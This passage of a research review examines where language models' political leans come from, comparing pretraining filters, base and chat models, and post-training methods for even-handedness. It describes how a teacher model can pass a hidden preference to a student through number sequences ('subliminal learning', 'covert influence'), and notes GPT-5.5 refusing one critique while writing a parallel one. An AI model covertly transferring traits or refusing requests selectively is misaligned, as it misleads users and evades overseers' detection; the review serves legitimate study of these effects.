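| Taxation | right, by 0.03 | right, by 0.13 |
| Death penalty | right, by 0.15 | left, by 0.48 |

A general sympathy for the left would not produce this pattern. The researchers couldn't identify the cause, but they suggest that the models may have learned in pretraining which issues are politically charged. Pythia's pretraining corpus, the Pile, contains plenty of political text, so the experiment shows that later training without political content can produce or reveal a lean, but not that a model never trained on political text would have one. GPT-3.5 also wrote the political statements and may have made one side sound more factual. Training the same models with the true and false labels swapped would help test whether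 the lean is linked to truth. A shift to the right would suggest that it is.

Training on non-political text can also change a model's score on a political test without changing its political attitudes. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, fine-tuned four chat models on eight datasets and gave every version the Political Compass Test. Four datasets were political, including partisan news and conversations with American voters. The other four were film reviews, general conversations, mathematics problems and summaries of scientific papers.

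The neutral datasets changed the scores significantly in 26 of 32 comparisons, and the political ones in 24 of 32. Mistral's economic score moved by 4.3 points after training on science summaries, but by 2.4 after training on summaries of political news. The direction of the shifts differed between models and datasets. Kamal and colleagues take these results as a reason to doubt the test, since people don't change their politics after reading mathematical formulas. Their doubt seems right, because training on any narrow task can change how a model chooses from a list of options, which would appear in the test as a political shift. Anyone comparing a filtered model with an unfiltered one would therefore have to give both exactly the same post-training.

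### Piecing together what no document states

A filter normally judges one document at a time. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model could learn something that no single document reveals. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between well-known cities and five cities given code names, such as "City 50337". One of the five was Paris. The training data included only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres from the coded city, and they added small errors to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to memorised distances.

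After about 5,000 examples per place, the model named the right city 56% of the time on average. It could also use what it had inferred. When the researchers asked which food was common in the hidden city, with dishes from neighbouring countries as the other options, it gave the correct dish an average probability of 57%.

Another task was more like learning a political lean, because the hidden information was a proportion. The researchers trained models on the results of single coin flips, from a coin that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. One flip gives almost no evidence of which coin it was, and the researchers calculated that it takes at least 122 flips to tell them apart with 90% confidence. The models' answers were not very accurate, but those trained on the 80% coin generally gave that figure a higher probability. From these probabilities, the researchers could identify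 the right coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

Suppose landlords are villains in 70% of the novels in which they appear, and none of these novels mentions rent control. A filter for political topics would keep them all, so a model could still learn how often landlords are villains. A model might also infer from housing advertisements and tenants' letters about their bills that rents are capped, even if it had never read about rent control. Removing documents by topic therefore does not guarantee that a model will not learn political attitudes or facts.

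The comparison has limits. Treutlein and colleagues found the ability unreliable, and thought models of the time were unlikely to make the more complex inferences that would matter for safety. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, so newer models may be more capable. But their training sets contained thousands of clues to a few hidden facts, whereas in a pretraining corpus the clues would be scattered among irrelevant documents.

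The models had also already learned where Paris was, and only had to connect a new name to it. A model without political knowledge would have no concept of rent control to connect the clues to. In *Deep Ignorance*, models trained without the biology documents scored near chance on fill-in questions, so they had apparently not reconstructed much of the missing knowledge from the rest of the corpus. Those models were small, however. None of these researchers ran the experiment that would settle the question, which is to test whether a model learns a stance on rent caps from the way novels portray landlords.

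Such inferences would be hard to predict before training. When the researchers put up to 200 of the training documents in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of training on them, the model essentially failed at both the city and the coin tasks. A model asked to search samples of a corpus for hidden clues would probably miss much of what a model could learn from training on the whole corpus.

### Preferences passed on through numbers

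The remaining text may also come from another language model. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that such text can pass on a trait without mentioning it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A system prompt tells one model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences of random three-digit numbers.
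3. The researchers delete any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They train a second model, the student, on the remaining answers, without showing it the system prompt.
5. They ask the student what its favourite animal is.

The student sometimes names cats, even though a filter for text about cats would have removed nothing. One proposed explanation is that a model's tokens are entangled, so making "cat" more likely also makes certain numbers more likely, and training on those numbers makes "cat" more likely.

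The effect is most consistent when the teacher and the student derive from the same model, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026). This fits the explanation, since models with different parameters would probably have different entanglements. It also matters to developers, who often have one model write training text for another. If a left-leaning chat model writes mathematics exercises for a new version built on the same base model, the new version might pick up the lean even though none of the exercises is about politics. Exercises from an unrelated model would be less likely to pass on a lean. The danger seems greater in post-training than at the start of pretraining, when a model has random parameters and so doesn't normally share a starting point with any teacher.

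It may also be easy to avoid. Nief and colleagues found the effect in open models only with LoRA, a common method of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters W₀ unchanged and trains a small correction to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are narrow matrices. Their shared dimension, the rank r, limits how complex the correction can be, and α sets the correction's strength. Preferences usually transferred best at a middle rank, which differed from animal to animal. The effect disappeared when the researchers instead trained all the parameters, as most pretraining does.

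The prompt mattered just as much. In one test, the teacher preferred wolves, and the student was trained with a system prompt saying that it was ChatGPT. Asked about animals, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under the same prompt, but in only 0.9% under the default prompt of Qwen, the model it was based on. A political lean that depended this much on the prompt might never appear in ordinary use, or might appear only under the system prompt that a company uses for its product. Cloud and colleagues did find the effect reliably in models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains them.

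*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) uses the term "covert influence" for any bias that passes through data in which neither a human reader nor a language model sees much trace of it. In one variant, the teacher model doesn't need to write anything. Researchers use its preferences to select pairs of answers from an existing dataset, and training on those pairs transfers the bias.

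That variant suggests a problem with using a language model to filter pretraining data. When the model decides which documents to delete, it also selects the ones that remain, so if it has a political lean, its choices could leave a trace of that lean in a corpus with no political documents. This is speculative, because the known method selects examples for their agreement with a biased teacher, whereas a filter would select them by topic.

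The drift is easier to see when the generated text is political. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) repeatedly trained models on model-generated tweets, starting from human tweets with different political leans. A moderate left-wing lean grew stronger, a moderate right-wing lean reversed, and extreme leans on either side weakened. A topic filter would catch most of those tweets, but it would not flag a list of numbers, which has no political topic to detect.

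### Models that have read only old text

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that narrow training on harmless but dated text, such as obsolete names for birds, made a model adopt the outlook of the period the text came from on other subjects. They call this kind of effect weird generalization. The added text was not about society, so the model must have learned about the period in pretraining, and the old names apparently prompted it to answer as someone from that time.

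A model that picks up some old attitudes may still be far from writing convincingly as someone from the past. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that telling a modern model to write as if it lived in the past didn't produce convincing results. It describes pretraining on text from the period as the only method guaranteed to avoid anachronism.

Several teams have now done this with models of a useful size. The largest is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and case law. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) compared its moral attitudes with those of GPT-5.5. The researchers turned 12 old survey questions into unfinished sentences on subjects such as contraception, capital punishment, gun permits and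 women in high office. Each model had to complete every sentence with a judgment and a reason, 25 times with random sampling and once by always choosing the most likely token.

The two models gave opposing answers on 10 of the 12 subjects. Talkie described the death penalty for murder and spanking a child who misbehaves as justifiable, though its answers on spanking were divided. It described marriage between people of different races as unsuccessful because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

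Ten out of 12 probably overstates how much the models differ on moral questions in general. The researchers wanted contested subjects, and they chose some of the questions from those on which public opinion had changed most. They also restricted GPT-5.5 to two options, because 94 of its 300 answers in an earlier round commented on the question without taking a position. Without this restriction, its answers would have seemed more balanced and less opposed to talkie's.

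It is also unclear how well talkie represents opinion in 1930. The researchers could compare its answers with early Gallup polls on eight of the subjects, and the majority view matched on five, but the polls date from 1936 or later. *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* argues that such models reflect the archives that happen to survive rather than the minds or populations of the past. People who could write and publish are overrepresented. For example, a labourer's views on marriage are less likely to have reached a library than a clergyman's.

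Even so, the result is some of the most direct evidence about pretraining on a whole corpus. Talkie's data ended decades before today's arguments about gun laws or gay teachers, yet the model readily took positions on both, so missing the modern debate didn't make it neutral. But newspapers and court cases from before 1931 are full of political argument, so the result doesn't show what happens when politics is removed. A model trained on the same text without the political documents would come much closer to answering that question.

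The comparison with GPT-5.5 also mixes the effect of the data with differences in size and later training. A better comparison would use the second base model that talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* lists, which has the same architecture and the same amount of training computation. Yakura and colleagues say this model learned from modern web text, and they recommend it for a follow-up study. Another option is Ranke-4B, a family of models with cut-off years from 1913 to 1946 that *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes. Giving all of them the same questions could show whether attitudes shift as later text enters the corpus.

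### What leaks back in

Filtering by date is about the simplest way to filter text, yet it still lets some later text through. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, pretrained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from books in Harvard's library. They had to remove modern library stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses from the scans. Another historical model still writes "Digitized by Google", and a third, talkie, can name the US president in 1936, although its training data should end before 1931. No marker as simple as a date identifies political text, so a political filter would presumably let more through.

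The researchers checked their cut-off by applying a measure closely related to perplexity to descriptions of historical events, such as wars and inventions. Descriptions of events after the cut-off years were harder for the historical models to predict, while a modern Llama model's scores stayed fairly flat across the centuries. A developer could test a politically filtered model the same way, using descriptions of laws and elections. This would show whether the filter had removed knowledge, but not whether a political lean remained. A model can also score well on such a measure without faithfully reproducing the voice of its period. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that models pretrained only on historical text did best when judged by the probabilities they gave to period answers, but that no model they tested represented the past in a fully persuasive way.

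Post-training is the larger source of leakage. Its example answers usually come from people or other language models, and Luo and colleagues warn that these reintroduce modern language and perspectives. They argue that deleting references to modern events isn't enough because word choice also conveys a modern outlook. They therefore accepted an example answer only if every word came from a particular passage written before 1913, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". This left 287,860 examples in the larger of their two training sets.

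Talkie's makers were less strict. They took example answers from old etiquette manuals and encyclopedias, but then used a language model as a judge to improve the chat version. Yakura and colleagues say in one place that the talkie they tested was instruction-tuned and in another that it was not, so it is unclear whether the judge influenced the attitudes they recorded.

Hardly any developer of a commercial chatbot would accept a rule as strict as the one for the 1913 model. A developer who removed political text from pretraining would probably still train the model afterwards on ordinary example conversations written by people or models with political views. Even if those conversations were all about cooking and spreadsheets, the model could learn from their wording some of the outlook that the filter was meant to remove.

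## Base and chat models compared: what post-training changes

If ordinary example conversations can bring back an outlook that a filter removed, it matters how much of a model's stance comes from post-training. A base model and the chat model built on it share pretraining data, so comparing their answers should isolate what post-training adds. Two studies from 2026 seem to give opposite results. In one, the base model wrote partisan text and the chat model wrote balanced text. In the other, most base models were close to neutral and the chat models were not.

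### A partisan direction inside Llama

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The comparison relies on a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers instead of its text. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, describes how it works. Tam ran 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress, posted between 2016 and 2023, through the chat model. At each of its 32 layers (successive stages of computation), the model represents a text as a list of 4,096 numbers, h. Tam trained the probe to tell from these numbers whether a Republican or a Democrat had written the tweet. The probe learned a weight for each number, and the weights together form a direction, ω. A text's partisan score is

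s = h · ω = Σ hᵢωᵢ

Positive scores lean Republican and negative scores lean Democratic. At layer 18, which Tam used from then on, the probe scored a random Republican tweet higher than a random Democratic one more than 93% of the time. When Tam asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right 64.4% of the time. The model's internal numbers therefore contain more information about partisanship than its answers do.

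Tam then gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences. Some were political, such as "Medicare for All would", and others were about history, science or how to cook a steak.

| Partisan score | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Average | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |

The two models also wrote different kinds of text. The base model continued the sentence about Medicare for All with "be a disaster for the American people", while the chat model replied that it "is a proposed healthcare reform" and described it. The base model took liberal positions too, calling Donald Trump's presidency "a disaster for the environment" and abortion access "a right, not a privilege". It completed a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in the foundation's own voice. Such continuations are to be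 expected from a model that predicts how a document continues, because documents that open with such words often have an author with a strong view.

Tam used a *sparse autoencoder* to see what had changed inside the model. This second network rewrites the 4,096 numbers as a combination of a few "features" from a dictionary of 32,768. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable kind of text. Tam read the tweets that activated each feature most and identified five features with clear political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden or progressive advocacy on abortion and guns. These features were active on a few of the 84 prompts in the base model and on none in the chat model.

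Tam concludes that post-training leaves a model's partisan structure in place but disconnects it from what the model writes, so the neutrality is a "mask" over knowledge the model still has.

### Testing the claim of disconnection

There is good evidence that the model's information about partisanship survives post-training. The probe works on the chat model, and Lerner and Yvon found that post-training hardly changes how well a model predicts different parties' texts.

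The evidence about the base model's internal states is weaker. Tam trained the probe only on the chat model, and warns in a footnote that the base model's scores shouldn't be read as partisan. The narrower range of scores after post-training shows that the chat model's internal states are more alike along one direction, but not that they are less partisan. Showing that they are less partisan would require a second probe, trained on the base model.

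The scores are hard to interpret even for the chat model. Its average of 0.169 is further to the Republican side than the average Republican tweet, at 0.080, yet Tam found its texts balanced. Tam attributes 0.114 of the average to a constant that reflects where the congressional tweets lie on the scale. That is hard to reconcile with the tweets' own scores, because Democratic tweets averaged −0.086, so the average of all tweets must be below 0.080. Most of the remaining score that Tam can explain comes from a feature for formal writing with numbered points, which Republicans happened to use more in the tweets, so the probe seems to measure style as well as politics.

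The format of the prompts may also have narrowed the range. Developers normally wrap a chat model's prompts in markers, so every prompt ends with the same few tokens. If Tam took the scores from the last token, as with the tweets, the shared ending would make the chat model's states more alike. This could also help explain why only 244 different features were active in the chat model across all the prompts, compared with 706 in the base model.

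Tam stresses that the five political features were at zero in the chat model, not just weakened. But this kind of autoencoder keeps the 64 strongest features for each text and sets the rest to zero, so a feature that had dropped to 65th place would also show as zero. The features also tracked politics only roughly. One was active on six prompts in the base model, three of which were about a healthy breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car.

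The last part of the argument uses activation steering. Tam added a multiple α of a feature's direction, d, to both models' internal numbers while they wrote. The partisan scores of the two models shifted by exactly the same amount, which Tam takes as evidence that the chat model's representations still respond. But the equality follows from the definition of the score:

(h + αd) · ω − h · ω = α(d · ω)

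The model's own state, h, cancels out, so the shift would be the same for any model, even an untrained one. The texts are better evidence. When pushed towards dismissive or progressive language, the base model's text followed, while the chat model's text stayed balanced. But researchers can still bring back partisan output by changing the chat model's internal numbers, so post-training seems to have weakened the connection rather than severed it.

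This evidence comes from one small model from 2024 and relies on Tam's own judgement that its texts are balanced. Tam accepts that other developers' methods may work differently. Still, the base and chat versions had the same pretraining, and the base version wrote like a series of partisans while the chat version summarised the arguments. Removing political text from the pretraining data was evidently not necessary for that change.

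### Seven pairs of models and 28 pairs of countries

*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) tested whether the base and chat versions of seven models with 7 to 9 billion parameters favour particular countries. Mistral is French, Llama 3 and Gemma 4 are American, and Qwen 2.5, Baichuan 2, Yi 1.5 and GLM 4 are Chinese.

The test consisted of short scenarios with blanks for two countries. In one, a military aircraft from the first country enters the second country's airspace, and the second shoots it down. The researchers filled the blanks with 28 pairs of countries and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. A model that really favours China should name China in answer to the first question and the other country in answer to the second. The researchers analysed the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the models' answers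 usually reversed in this way, and averaged the results over both orders of the countries.

The researchers report the results in log-odds:

log-odds = ln(P(China) / P(other country))

Each P is the probability the model gives that answer, and zero means that both answers are equally likely. Qwen's chat model averaged +2.91, which corresponds to giving China's side about 18 times the probability of the other side (e^2.91 ≈ 18), or roughly 95% to 5%. Its base model averaged −0.15, or about 46% to 54%, which was not significantly different from neutral. The table shows all four Chinese models, prompted in English.

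| Model | Developer | Base | Chat | Odds for China in the chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 | 18 to 1 |
| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 | 1.2 to 1 |
| GLM 4 | Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 | 0.9 to 1 |
| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 | 0.5 to 1 |

Three of the four Chinese models moved towards China after post-training, and all three Western models moved away from it, by 0.72 to 2.04. Bladon and Bent conclude that six of the seven moved in the direction associated with the developer's home region. If each model were equally likely to move in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur one time in eight, so the count alone is weak evidence. A test that also uses the size of the shifts gives a probability of about 3%.

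"Towards home" also overstates the pattern. The Western models only moved away from China, and Mistral's chat model disfavoured France too when prompted in English. GLM moved towards China, but only to an almost neutral position. Its base model was so unlike the other six that the researchers suspect it had already received some instruction training, and they exclude it from their claim that base models are nearly neutral.

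Only Qwen ended up clearly in favour of China. The result held under several rewordings, and about half of the effect remained when the researchers told the model to answer as neutrally as possible. With invented countries, Qwen favoured one with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, and disfavoured one called Bretherland. Since this preference responds to the sound of a name, it isn't stored as a fact about China, and deleting news reports about China might not remove it.

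Ordinary users would probably see a smaller effect. When Qwen wrote a sentence or two of reasoning first, its log-odds at the point of answering fell to +0.84, or about 2.3 to 1. Its written answers were split almost evenly between the countries because it tended to pick option B, whichever country that was.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) provides separate evidence that post-training changed how Qwen handles China. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5's base model until its internal activity matched the chat model's on harmless text. The match held on other subjects, but not on politically sensitive topics about China. The same procedure with Llama 2 produced no such gap. The researchers can't tell whether Alibaba intended the difference. This result complements Bladon and Bent's, because their scenarios left out topics such as Taiwan and Tiananmen.

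However, chat models sometimes influence a base model's pretraining data. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) notes that Alibaba used earlier chat models to filter Qwen 2.5's pretraining data and write some of it. Some effects of post-training may therefore have entered the base model through its data.

### What the language of the prompt changes

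Bladon and Bent repeated the test in French and Chinese. The clearest change was in Mistral's chat model, whose log-odds of favouring France rose from −1.46 in English to +0.45 in French. Prompting in the developer's language therefore shifted the model from disfavouring the developer's country to favouring it. But in English the two permitted answers had a combined probability of only 9%, compared with about 60% in French, so the English score reflects a small part of what the model might have written.

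When prompted in Chinese, five of the seven chat models became more favourable to China, Mistral by as much as 2.64. Qwen and Baichuan became less favourable, though Qwen still scored +1.92. The base models also became more favourable to China in Chinese, and the chat models' average shift wasn't significantly larger. So the effect of language may come partly from pretraining, which would fit Waight and colleagues' finding that a country's media influence answers in its language.

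Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a more uniform pattern in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, with all 11 models, including the American ones, leaning further towards China in Mandarin. Their questions were about tensions between the United States and China, whereas Bladon and Bent used generic incidents between many countries. News coverage in the two languages probably differs more on real disputes than on invented incidents such as an airspace violation. Bladon and Bent also had Claude translate their scenarios, so some of the differences between languages could come from its wording.

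### Whether the base models really had no lean

Bladon and Bent's title seems to contradict the corpus audit in which Ceron and colleagues found that most base models already lean the same way as their training data. This may be because the subjects differ. Web text has a clear majority view on environmental protection, but probably none on whether Canada or Indonesia was right to shoot down an aircraft. A model could therefore learn a lean on policy in pretraining and a lean towards a country in post-training.

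That can't be the whole explanation, because another comparison found that base models were nearly neutral on policy too. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had the base and chat versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 support or oppose proposals from two large surveys of American voters, on issues such as abortion, guns and immigration. The base models mostly scored near the political centre, while all three chat models scored close to voters who call themselves strong Democrats. On the 2022 survey, strong Democrats averaged −3.06 and the chat models about −2.75. Qwen's chat version scored 3.4 points to the left of its base version, and Llama's scored 1.0 point to the left. Llama's base model was already at −1.73, between weak and strong Democrats.

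The audit and this comparison can both be right because they measure different things. A correlation ignores the overall scale of the numbers. Suppose a chat model's stances on three policies are 0.6, 0.5 and −0.5, and its base model's are 0.06, 0.05 and −0.05. Both sets correlate equally well with the training data, but a test of how far each model is from the centre would find a lean only in the chat model. OLMo 3's base and chat versions similarly lean the same way on each policy area but differ in strength, and the base model had no significant stance on two of the eight areas. Pretraining may therefore set the direction of a model's lean, while post-training adds most of its strength.

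Post-training might also just make an existing lean easier to measure. As Debevc and colleagues warned, answers that don't depend on the question can look neutral, and base models often give such answers. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reports that OLMo's base model answered "no" to all 1,222 questions. The 70-billion-parameter Llama base model gave "yes" an average probability of 55%, with a standard deviation across questions of 9 percentage points, compared with 41 for the chat version. The base model's answers evidently depended much less on the question than the chat model's did.

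Aldahoul and colleagues checked for one such habit by reversing the order of the options. They excluded Mistral Nemo because its base version always picked the option named first. The other three base models mostly gave the same answers in either order. But a model that always chose "support" would also pass this check, and it would express a mix of liberal and conservative views because some of the proposals are liberal and others conservative. The base models gave a nearly even mix like this, so their central scores may be weak evidence of their politics.

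Bladon and Bent acknowledge the problem. They argue that their test can detect a preference in Qwen, since it found one in the chat model. But that result doesn't show that the test also works on the base model. A useful check would be to give the base models scenarios in which one country is plainly in the wrong. If a base model still gave both countries equal probability, its neutral score on the real scenarios would not be evidence of neutrality.

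Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, showed models social media posts by politicians from 23 countries and asked in five ways whether the model supported each post, opposed it, was neutral or wasn't sure. The base models hardly ever gave neutral answers, and post-training made those answers more common.

| Share of neutral answers | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0% | 11.4% |
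| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 3.1% | 22.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 5.1% | 16.2% |

With neutral and unsure answers left out, Qwen's consistency across the five questions rose from 63.0% to 70.3% after post-training, while Gemma's hardly changed.

Base and chat models answer political questions differently, which helps reconcile Tam's results with those of Aldahoul and colleagues. A base model takes whichever side the wording suggests, so its partisan answers can cancel out when averaged. Post-training teaches the model to give balanced or neutral answers where the format allows them. When the chat model has to support or oppose a policy, it picks a side more consistently than the base model does, usually the left. A politically filtered base model could therefore score near zero on a questionnaire whether or not the filter had worked.

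### The same base model with different post-training

Comparisons of released models can't show which part of post-training matters, because companies rarely publish the details. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did the post-training themselves. They trained base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, each on one of two popular sets of example answers. WildChat contains real conversations with ChatGPT, and Alpaca contains tasks and answers written by a language model. The researchers then asked the models open-ended questions on 11 topics, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

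On immigration, the smallest Llama model became much more neutral after training on WildChat. The average probability of a neutral stance rose by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. After training on Alpaca, neutrality hardly changed, but support for immigration rose by 0.15. The training examples explain the difference, since 72% of the relevant ones the researchers sampled from WildChat were neutral, while 67% of those from Alpaca were supportive. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them political views.

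Preference training on two standard datasets then changed the stances very little, because the preferred and rejected answers in those datasets mostly took similar positions. When the researchers created pairs that took opposite sides, one common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), shifted the stances substantially. So a developer can change a model's politics at this step, but probably won't do it unintentionally.

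Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the political mix directly. They took 200 survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans choose different answers, and put reworded versions of some of them into the training data. The share of Democratic answers ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They measured the result as

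agreement = D / (D + R)

where D and R are the numbers of questions on which the trained model gave the Democratic or the Republican answer. If the model only copied its data, 70% Democratic answers would give an agreement of 0.7. On the questions covered in training, the scores were more extreme than the data, so a modest majority became a larger one. Having the models reason before answering brought the scores close to the proportions in the data. The lean also carried over to questions that the training hadn't covered, though less strongly.

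The experiment started with ordinary base models, including Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, and the researchers could move their answers almost all the way to either party, despite any lean from pretraining. But the training consisted of survey questions with one answer each, so it was far more concentrated than the political part of a normal post-training set. Slanted documents make up less than 3% of OLMo 3's example answers, and nobody has shown how strongly training amplifies such a diluted imbalance.

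The mix of answers needed to correct a political lean depended on the training method. A second round of training on a roughly even mix of example answers from both sides brought every version of Llama back to equal agreement with both parties. With DPO, an even mix changed the models little, and strongly partisan ones needed a clear majority of answers from the other side.

### Different base models with the same post-training

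The opposite experiment holds post-training constant and changes the base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, 2026) reports this comparison for reward models, which score answers during post-training. Those built on Llama favoured words connected with "agency", such as achievement and independence, while those built on Gemma favoured words connected with "communion", such as care and belonging. The difference remained when the preference data and training procedure were identical, and it persisted when the researchers varied the source and amount of data. They traced it to the pretrained models.

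This is the best evidence among these comparisons that a lean from pretraining can survive later training. However, it concerns broad psychological values, not party politics, and Llama and Gemma differ in more than their pretraining data. If political stances behave similarly, a reward model built on a base model trained without political text could still inherit a value such as independence. That value could then influence how the reward model scores answers about taxes or rent control, even if no example in the preference data covered those topics.

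## Training a model to be even-handed: methods and results

A political lean from pretraining matters less if developers can later train it out of the model's answers. Ordinary post-training changes political answers mostly as a side effect of teaching a model to follow instructions, but developers can also train for even-handedness deliberately. The model then learns to treat the two sides alike while keeping what it learned about politics, including any internal partisan structure.

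### What counts as unequal treatment

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe one such method in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. They define political bias as inconsistency. Someone who hates all animals equally, they point out, isn't biased against cats in particular. By the same reasoning, a model that criticises Christianity harshly isn't biased against it if the model criticises Islam just as harshly when asked.

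When asked to criticise Christianity, GPT-5.5 listed ten kinds of harm, including sexual abuse by clergy and support for colonialism. When asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered to discuss particular laws and movements instead. Either answer might be defensible by itself, but a user who sees only one can't detect the difference. The researchers call this covert political bias.

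Their test has 50 pairs of subjects with similar roles on opposite sides of American politics, such as Obama and Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. The model has to argue both for and against each subject. Another model then scores the answers in two ways:

- For *sentiment consistency*, it reads the two answers in a pair together and looks for 38 techniques of slanted writing, such as presenting a group's most extreme members as typical. It decides whether the pair shows no bias, slight bias or frequent bias.
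- For *helpfulness consistency*, it rates each answer separately as unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful.

The test needs both scores because a model can do well on either one and still behave badly. A model that hedges every answer treats the sides alike but helps nobody. A model that uncritically writes whatever the user wants is helpful but may manipulate readers in a different direction each time.

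The name "helpfulness consistency" is slightly misleading, because the score is an average of separate ratings. If a partially helpful answer counts as half, a model that fully helped with every left-wing request and refused every right-wing one would score 50%, the same as a model that partially helped with both.

This standard differs from Stray's maximum equal approval, which applies to a single answer that covers both sides. Phan and colleagues ask for one side at a time and compare answers across conversations. A model could meet both by explaining the tenants' and the landlords' cases when asked about rent control in general, and by writing equally strong essays when asked to argue for or against it.

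### How consistency training works

The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, with reinforcement learning:

1. For each training topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a left-leaning answer and a right-leaning answer as reference points.
2. Qwen wrote its own answers to prompts on the topic.
3. Gemini placed each of Qwen's answers on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right) by comparing it with the two reference points. It also rated how helpful the answer was.
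4. The training procedure strengthened whatever earned a high reward.

The reward for an answer y was

r(y) = r_balance(b) × r_help(h)

where b is the answer's position on the scale and h is its helpfulness. The first factor is highest at the midpoint, 3, and falls off on both sides. The second is zero for a broken answer, small for fence-sitting and large for real help. Because the formula multiplies the two factors, a perfectly balanced but useless answer earns nothing. If the researchers had added them instead, with equal weight, such an answer could have earned half the maximum.

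On a second set of prompts, the researchers rewarded helpfulness alone. Each set had only about 500 prompts, and they used LoRA, so they trained just a small number of added weights.

GPT-5.5 then scored the finished model, because a model trained to score well with Gemini might have learned Gemini's particular standard of balance. The last column of the table gives results on a separate public test from Anthropic that measures whether a model helps both sides equally.

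| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Anthropic's even-handedness test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

The small trained model outscored every commercial model on all three measures. It had an advantage on the first two, since the researchers trained it with the same list of 38 techniques that the test uses. The gain on Anthropic's test is more convincing because its prompts are quite different.

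Even after training, the model did not always treat the sides alike. Assuming that no bias counts as 100%, slight bias as 50% and frequent bias as 0%, its score of 61.5% means that between 39% and 77% of the pairs still showed some bias, and the share for GPT-5.5 was at least 62%.

The table also shows that a model's score can differ widely depending on what the test measures. GPT-5.5 scored 90% for helping both sides to the same extent but only 38% for writing about them in the same way. A high score on the first kind of test therefore doesn't rule out slanted wording.

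### Side effects and limits

The training also changed answers that it hadn't targeted. In one test, the researchers made Qwen choose between outcomes for different groups of people and used its choices to calculate how much it valued each group's lives. Before training, Qwen valued every non-white racial group less than white people. Afterwards, its values for all four groups were much closer to equal. Its choices between American policy proposals also became more centrist, although they stayed within the same range as before. So a model can learn to write evenly about both sides while its choices between policies change little.

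Phan and colleagues suggest that developers could aim for the conclusions of a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group that deliberates before recommending a policy. They don't treat the political centre as the goal, because the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily what most people would agree on.

The training reportedly preserved the model's overall helpfulness, and helpfulness on political requests nearly doubled. These scores don't show whether the model became worse at other tasks, such as mathematics or programming, though a small correction trained on 1,000 prompts seems unlikely to do much damage. Since the reward penalises hedging and refusal, the trained model is presumably more willing to write one-sided political material for anyone who asks. That may be a bigger problem because, although it treats both sides equally, it also helps propagandists on both sides.

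The reference answers from Gemini are a weakness of the method. If the left-leaning answers are mild and the right-leaning ones extreme, the model learns to treat a midpoint to the right of centre as balanced. The researchers checked answers from several models before choosing Gemini's, but they haven't tried answers that people wrote and labelled. The topics are also American, and each test covers a single exchange, so the tests don't measure whether a model treats users differently after they mention a political opinion in a long conversation about something else.

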